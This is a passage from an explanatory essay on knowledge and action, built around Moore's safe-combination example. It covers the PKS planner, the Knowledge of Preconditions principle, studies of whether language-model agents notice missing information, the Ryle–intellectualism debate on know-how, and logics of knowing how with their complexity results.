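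Their planner PKS, which they described in papers of 2002 and 2004, uses Moore's safe as a test case and needs no branches for it. It keeps different kinds of knowledge in separate databases. One, Kf, contains facts that the agent knows. Another, Kv, contains terms whose value the agent will know by the time it acts, even if the planner doesn't know the value yet. In simplified form, planning for the safe looks like this:

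| Step | Added to Kf | Added to Kv |
|---|---|---|
| start | John is at the safe; the combination is on the paper | |
| read(paper) | | combination(safe) |
| dial(combination(safe)) | the safe is open | |

Dialing requires a number whose value John will know by then. The planner can use combination(safe) only in steps that come after John reads the paper, because the term isn't in Kv until then. The finished plan has two steps, reading and dialing, however many combinations there are. When John carries out the plan, the digits he has read replace the term. The ground robot's request to itself served the same purpose.

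Other planners kept a set of all the worlds compatible with the agent's knowledge and worked out the effect of each action in every world. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts can produce more than a million worlds. PKS avoids tracking them by updating its databases directly, but it draws weaker inferences because the databases can't hold every kind of partial knowledge.

The planner also relies on a shortcut that Moore had wanted to avoid, because a programmer has to state that reading the paper adds the combination to Kv. The 2004 version can infer some knowledge that the programmer hasn't stated as the effect of an action. For example, if an agent pours a liquid on a healthy lawn and then finds the lawn dead, the planner can infer that the liquid was poisonous.

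### When a condition must never be broken

Moore and Morgenstern asked what an agent must know to be able to rely on a plan. Moses (2015), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, starts from the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, which states that if a condition is necessary for an agent to perform an action, then the agent must also know that the condition holds.

Suppose a cash machine must pay out only if the account covers the amount. If it pays without knowing whether the account does, there is a possible case in which it has the same information but the account holds too little. The machine's actions depend only on its information, so it would pay in that case too and break the rule. A machine that never breaks the rule must therefore know that the account covers the amount before it pays. If it loses its connection to the bank and has no other way to find out, it has to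 refuse even customers with plenty of money.

The proof requires that the condition hold in every possible case in which the action occurs, not merely that it be desirable, and that the agent's information determine whether the agent performs the action. "Know" has the same idealized sense as in Moore's theory.

John's lucky guess is therefore not a counterexample. He can dial 34125 whether or not it is the combination, so being right isn't a necessary condition for dialing it. If a single wrong number sets off an alarm and John must never set it off, being right becomes necessary, and he has to know the combination before he dials. To *open* the safe by dialing, John needs the right combination, but whether the safe opens depends on more than his information, so the second assumption fails in this case.

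The principle is most useful when several agents have to act in order. Suppose Ann must switch off the alarm before Bob unlocks the vault, and Bob must unlock the vault before Carol opens the safe. Bob must know that Ann has acted, and Carol must know that Bob has. Since Bob acts only if he knows that Ann has acted, Carol must also know that Bob knew this. Whoever designs the procedure must therefore make sure that Carol receives information about Bob as well as a message from Ann that the alarm is off.

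### Language-model agents

In all these systems, somebody has written down what each action requires. A language-model agent, which works from instructions in ordinary language, usually has no such list. It has to notice that it lacks a fact and ask for it or look it up.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang 2025) tested whether models can tell which fact is missing from a problem. Each problem, in logic, planning or school mathematics, left out one piece of information needed to solve it. The model had to pick, from several options, the question whose answer would make the problem solvable. The leading models did well in mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They could often solve the complete version of a problem but not pick the right question for the incomplete one. Moore's idealized agent would pick the right question whenever it could solve the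 complete problem, because it would see at once which answer would let it continue.

The test offers a model a list of questions, which reveals, or at least strongly suggests, that something is missing. Vijayvargiya, Zhou, Yerukola and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, came closer to ordinary work by giving coding agents real software problems from a standard benchmark with details removed from the descriptions. The agents either worked from these descriptions alone or could also question a simulated user who had the full description. Interaction improved performance by up to 74%, so the agents could make good use of the answers. But the models had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, which an agent must do to know when to ask.

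Both studies tested models since replaced by much stronger ones, so their percentages can't be applied to the agents of late 2026. The studies do separate two abilities that the planners never had to exercise without help. PKS plans to read the paper because its description of dialing requires a known number. A coding agent with an incomplete description can start work at once and guess what is missing, much as John can dial 34111 without knowing whether it is the combination.

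## Knowing how and knowing that: is the safe a typical case?

John lacks a number that somebody could tell him in a few seconds. Much practical knowledge isn't like this. In 1980 Moore wrote that the theory seemed adequate for actions that "one can be told how to perform", but that riding a bicycle, playing the piano and speaking a language did not seem to fit it. Somebody may know how piano music is written and which fingers to use for each chord, but still be unable to play because they have never practised. Moore thought that the difference between this person and a concert pianist is not one of knowledge, in the theory's sense, and would probably have to be explained by physiology. His theory therefore treats skills as physical preconditions.

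This choice suits a planner, because a robot either has a working routine for gripping things or it doesn't, and facts about gripping won't give it one. It also explains why a broken wrist leaves John in the same position as being in another town, since in both cases he knows which action to take but can't take it. But it doesn't explain how people gain abilities through practice. Moore uses general principles to derive what John learns from reading a note, whereas a programmer representing piano lessons would have to state separately that lessons make people able to play.

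### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle argued in 1946, and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that something is the case. The opposing view, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, is called intellectualism. *Knowing How* (Cath 2019) separates two claims in the tradition Ryle started, that know-how isn't any kind of knowledge of facts and that it is some kind of ability or complex disposition. Moore's view is between Ryle's and intellectualism. He treats knowing how to open the safe as knowledge of a fact, and he agrees with Ryle that knowing facts isn't enough to make someone a pianist, but he doesn't call the pianist's skill knowledge.

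Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out several versions. Applied to a John who dials 34125, one of them goes like this:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it. John therefore uses his knowledge of how to open the safe.
2. If intellectualism is right, this is knowledge of some fact, such as that dialing 34125 opens the safe.
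3. To use knowledge of a fact, a person must first contemplate the fact.
4. Contemplating is also something John does, so he must use his knowledge of how to contemplate. By intellectualism this is knowledge of another fact, which he must contemplate first.
5. The same reasoning applies to that act of contemplation, and so on without end. John would never reach the dial.

People do open safes, so at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected intellectualism, but the other premises are easier to doubt. A clumsy person who trips doesn't use knowledge of how to tumble, though a clown who tumbles on purpose does. So at most, intentional actions use know-how, and contemplation need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without deciding to think about it. Carl Ginet also objected that people can use knowledge without contemplating it. Someone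 leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, acting on the knowledge that this opens the door, without formulating that thought.

Later versions of the regress argument do without the premise about contemplation. One assumes that using knowledge of a fact always requires know-how. Jason Stanley replied that using know-how would then require further know-how, so Ryle's own view would face the same regress. Another version concerns intelligent performances, which need not be intentional. A driver can check the blind spot intelligently without doing so intentionally, and choosing which piece of knowledge to apply can also be more or less intelligent. If know-how must guide every such performance, the regress returns. Intellectualists answer that a performance may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age.

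A computer escapes the regress because it carries out a program's basic operations without consulting another program. Moore compared an executable description to a program, so the regress can stop at the same point for his agents. Once John knows that the action is dialing 34125, he simply dials. He can do so because he has a capacity to act rather than knowledge of a further fact, which is close to what Ryle wanted to establish.

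Ryle made a similar point about logic, using a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further truth, that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more truths of the same kind doesn't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to perform an operation. Moore's logic can't represent this student, because its agents know every consequence of what they know. In effect, the theory assumes that every agent has perfect know-how in logic, and then explains other know-how in terms of facts.

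### A way to open the safe

The present debate began, as Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, notes, with an intellectualist account that Stanley and Timothy Williamson published in 2001. In the statement of it by Brogaard (2012), in *Knowledge-How*, a person knows how to do F if there is some relevant way of doing F that the person knows to be a way for them to do it. Written in the notation used for Moore, with his definition of Can from 1977 underneath, the account is:

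`∃w Know(A, w is a way for A to do F)`

`∃c Know(A, Res(Do(A, c), P))`

*Beyond knowing that* (2016), a survey of logics of knowledge, finds this general shape, ∃x Know(… x …), in Stanley and Williamson's account. We can extend the comparison to Moore's formula, which closely matches their account because both require one particular way or command that the agent knows to work.

Grammar is one reason for treating know-how as knowledge of an answer. Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, observes that "know how", "know what" and "know why" all put a question after the verb, so it is natural to read each as knowing an answer. Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, describes intellectualism as the view that a person who knows how to do something knows a true answer to the question of how they themselves could do it. Brogaard adds that John can know how Mary got home without any relevant ability,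 and finds no sign that "know how" changes its meaning when we say that he knows how to ski.

Unlike Stanley and Williamson's formula, Moore's requires, through Res, that the agent be able to carry out the command now. If John remembers the combination but is in another town, he can't open the safe by Moore's definition, but he knows how to open it by Stanley and Williamson's. Most people would also say he knows how. Moore blurred this difference in 1980, when he explained Can as knowing how to achieve P by performing the action.

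They also differ in how the agent must grasp the way. Suppose a swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner correctly believes this but would still drown in deep water. In Brogaard's version, Tim, a philosophy professor and convinced intellectualist, studies two books on skiing and finds on the slope that he can't ski. Stanley and Williamson reply that know-how requires a "practical mode of presentation". The beginner knows the way of swimming only as something to look at, not as something to do. Critics have called the notion obscure, and John Koethe worried that it reintroduces know-how under another name.

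In 2015 Carlotta Pavese proposed to explain the notion with computer programs. On her account, to represent a task practically is to break it down into instructions that one can execute, ending with one's most basic operations. This is very close to Moore's executable description, and his four-step definition of putting one block on another would be an example. But for Pavese, a representation is practical only if the agent can execute all its parts, so ability comes with the knowledge, whereas Moore treats the two separately. Pavese's condition, like Morgenstern's standard identifiers, rules out a combination given only as the solution of an equation that the reader can't solve.

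In 2011, Stanley tried to do without practical modes of presentation. "That is how you could swim" can describe what a beginner can do in their present physical state or what they could do after training, and he argued that only knowledge of the former amounts to knowing how. Ephraim Glick's counterexample is a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown.

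Her case is also a problem for Moore, since she has both the fact and, as Glick describes her, the physical ability. Moore could answer that memory loss changes the brain, so something physical is missing. But forgetting 34125 changes the brain too, so physiology doesn't distinguish a skill from knowledge of a combination. Ryle offers a better distinction in a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". John can open the safe once someone tells him the combination, but no sentence would enable the swimmer to swim. By this standard, the safe is typical of tasks for which the agent already has the skills and lacks a fact, such as telephoning someone or logging in to a computer, but it is a poor model for acquiring skills.

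### Know-how and ability apart

If know-how were simply ability, nobody could know how to do something without being able to do it. Yet a pianist with a broken arm still seems to know how to play. Ryle's followers can answer that the pianist keeps a general ability and is only prevented from using it. They can't give that answer to John Bengson and Marc Moffett's example of the Olympic skater Irina Slutskaya, who can't perform a jump with five rotations and never could, but knows exactly what performing it would involve. The example depends on the intuition that she knows how to perform the jump, and someone might say instead that she knows how the jump is *done*.

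Ability can also occur without know-how. *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, by Carter and Czarnecki, describes a popular strategy against Ryle's side that relies on alleged cases of this kind. *Beyond knowing that* gives the example of digestion. Healthy people digest food reliably, though hardly anyone would claim to know how.

Yuri Cath describes a case that threatens intellectualism instead. Jason finds a manual in a kitchen drawer and uses it to repair a leaking faucet. The previous owner's parrot typed the manual by dancing on a typewriter, happening to hit the right keys after fifty years of nonsense. Jason's belief about how to fix the faucet is true by luck, so by the usual standards it isn't knowledge. Yet he seems to know how to fix it. Brogaard defends intellectualism by arguing that some states of knowledge don't require justification.

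Suppose the parrot had typed 34125 and John trusted the note. By Moore's definition he can't open the safe, any more than if he had a lucky hunch. But a program that knows both the combination and what John believes can still predict that he will open it.

### One action for every world

Both formulas put the quantifier outside "Know", and the safe example shows why. In the case where John's paper lists three numbers, one of which is the combination, each row below is a world he considers possible.

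| Combination | Dial 34111 | Dial 34125 | Dial 34152 | Dial all three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34111 | opens | stays shut | stays shut | opens |
| 34125 | stays shut | opens | stays shut | opens |
| 34152 | stays shut | stays shut | opens | opens |

As with knowing that the safe has a combination and knowing what it is, the difference lies in the order of the quantifiers. Every row has an "opens" under one of the single numbers, but none of those three columns has "opens" all the way down. With w for a world and n for a number, the first line below is therefore true and the second is false:

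`∀w ∃n Opens(n, w)`

`∃n ∀w Opens(n, w)`

John knows how to open the safe only if some column has "opens" in every row. The "dial all three" column does, provided that a wrong number doesn't prevent later attempts from working. Munindar Singh also discusses a safe in the later of two studies called *Know-How*, but he assumes that one wrong attempt makes every later attempt fail. The "dial all three" column would then have "opens" only in its top row, and John wouldn't know how to open the safe.

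A logician can easily express the weaker claim by accident. Some logics have a single operator for "John has a strategy that achieves P". Putting "John knows that" in front of it means only that John knows he has some strategy or other. As *Beyond knowing that* explains, the stronger claim needs "knows" between "there is a strategy" and "it achieves P", and a single operator leaves no place for it.

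But the right order isn't enough. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, imagine a treasure behind one of two doors and a monster behind the other. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2" gets the treasure in both worlds, but an agent who doesn't know where the treasure is can't execute it. "Dial the combination" likewise works in every world, so it would be a full column in the table even if the agent didn't know the combination. The test works only if the columns are limited to actions the agent can carry out as described. Moore's rigid designators set such a limit, and so do the practical modes of presentation that intellectualists need for the swimmer. The hard part for both is to say which descriptions qualify.

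### Logics of knowing how

In the earlier *Know-How*, Singh objected that Moore and Morgenstern had worked out what an agent must know to execute a given plan, and not what it is to know how to achieve something. This is fair to the Can of 1980 and 1985, which takes a plan as an argument, but less fair to the definition of 1977, which requires only that there be some suitable command. Singh also wanted to cover agents that react to events instead of planning everything beforehand. A sailor may head straight for the equator and set the sails there according to the wind. Singh represents this as a tree, with one action at the root and different continuations for different circumstances. The agent need not have the tree in mind. In simplified notation, the resulting rule in *Know-How* is:

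`KnowHow(A, P) ↔ Know(A, P) ∨ ∃a Know(A, a is possible ∧ after a, KnowHow(A, P))`

Under the definition, an agent knows how to achieve P if it knows that P is already true, or if there is an action that it knows is possible and knows will leave it knowing how to achieve P, whatever else happens. These conditions involve only knowledge of facts, actions and their results, although Singh held that know-how can't be trivially reduced to knowledge of facts. They closely resemble Moore's rule for sequences, except that they don't name a plan. The definition gives the agent more freedom in how it acts but doesn't introduce a new kind of knowledge.

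Singh's trees have a finite depth, which is a problem for some loops. Suppose a vault opens after enough turns of a wheel, and John knows that some finite number will do but knows no upper limit. He can carry out "turn the wheel until the door opens", but no finite tree covers this plan, because for any depth there is a world in which the door needs more turns. Under Moore's 1980 rule, John can succeed by the loop if and only if he can succeed by one turn followed by the loop. That condition holds if he can do both and also if he can do neither, so the rule doesn't determine whether he can open the vault. Lespérance and colleagues regarded loops without a known limit as a key problem in earlier work, and developed an account of ability that handles them.

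Wang made knowing how a basic operator of a logic. Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true if there is a single sequence of actions that the agent can always complete from every situation where ψ holds, and that always ends with φ. Wang's example is a person who knows which floor they are on but not where on it. Going right and then up leads to safety from every possible starting point, whereas going up immediately fails from some. Wang restricts the logic to knowledge of how to reach a goal, such as baking a cake, and doesn't take swimming as a typical case.

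The condition ψ handles the case where John is away from the safe but knows how to open it *given* that he is at it. Surprisingly, if the condition is that John is at the safe and its combination is 34125, Kh holds even if John does not know the combination, because dialing 34125 always works under that condition. Moore had criticised McCarthy and Hayes for a very similar result. It is harmless here because it concerns only what John could do under the stated condition. To conclude that he knows how to open the safe as things are, one must add that he knows the condition holds, which Wang suggests as an extension.

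Some of the logic's principles match ordinary usage. If you know how to get from p to r and from r to q, you know how to get from p to q. But you may know how to fill a cup with tea and how to fill it with coffee without knowing how to do both at once. A less natural principle is that you know how to achieve whatever is already the case, by doing nothing. Wang offers a stronger operator that excludes this, since people wouldn't say they know how to digest.

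The 2015 logic can't represent the plan to read the note and then dial. It allows only fixed sequences of actions, and "read, then dial 34125" works in just one of John's hundred worlds. In *Distributed Knowing How*, Liu and Wang (2025) instead use strategies, which assign an action to each state of information. John's strategy is to read the note and then dial whichever of the hundred numbers is on it.

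Liu and Wang mainly study groups that know how to do something no member knows how to do. Two people may be able to move a couch that neither could move alone, or one mathematician may know how to prove a lemma and another how to get from the lemma to the theorem. With the safe, suppose John knows that the combination begins with 341 and Bill knows that it ends with 25. John's knowledge leaves a hundred possible worlds and Bill's leaves a thousand, but only one is compatible with both. The definition pools their knowledge, so the pair knows how to open the safe even before they have spoken, though they still have to tell each other their digits to open it.

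Computer scientists have also measured how hard it is to reason in these logics. Areces, Barceló and colleagues (2026) proved in *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* that, for Wang's original logic, deciding whether a set of claims about know-how could all be true together is no harder, in the standard classification, than the same question for propositional logic. This is because one can invent actions. A single action that always leads from ψ to φ is enough to make it true that somebody knows how to get from ψ to φ, provided that φ is possible at all.

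A planner has a fixed set of actions and must instead find out whether some sequence of them works. This problem is PSPACE-complete. In *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is Δ₂ᵖ-Complete*, Wang and de Haan (2026) placed the corresponding question for group know-how in a class that lies within PSPACE, so the planner's problem is potentially harder. A likely reason is that a strategy needs only one action for each state of information, while a fixed sequence that must work without new information can be extremely long.
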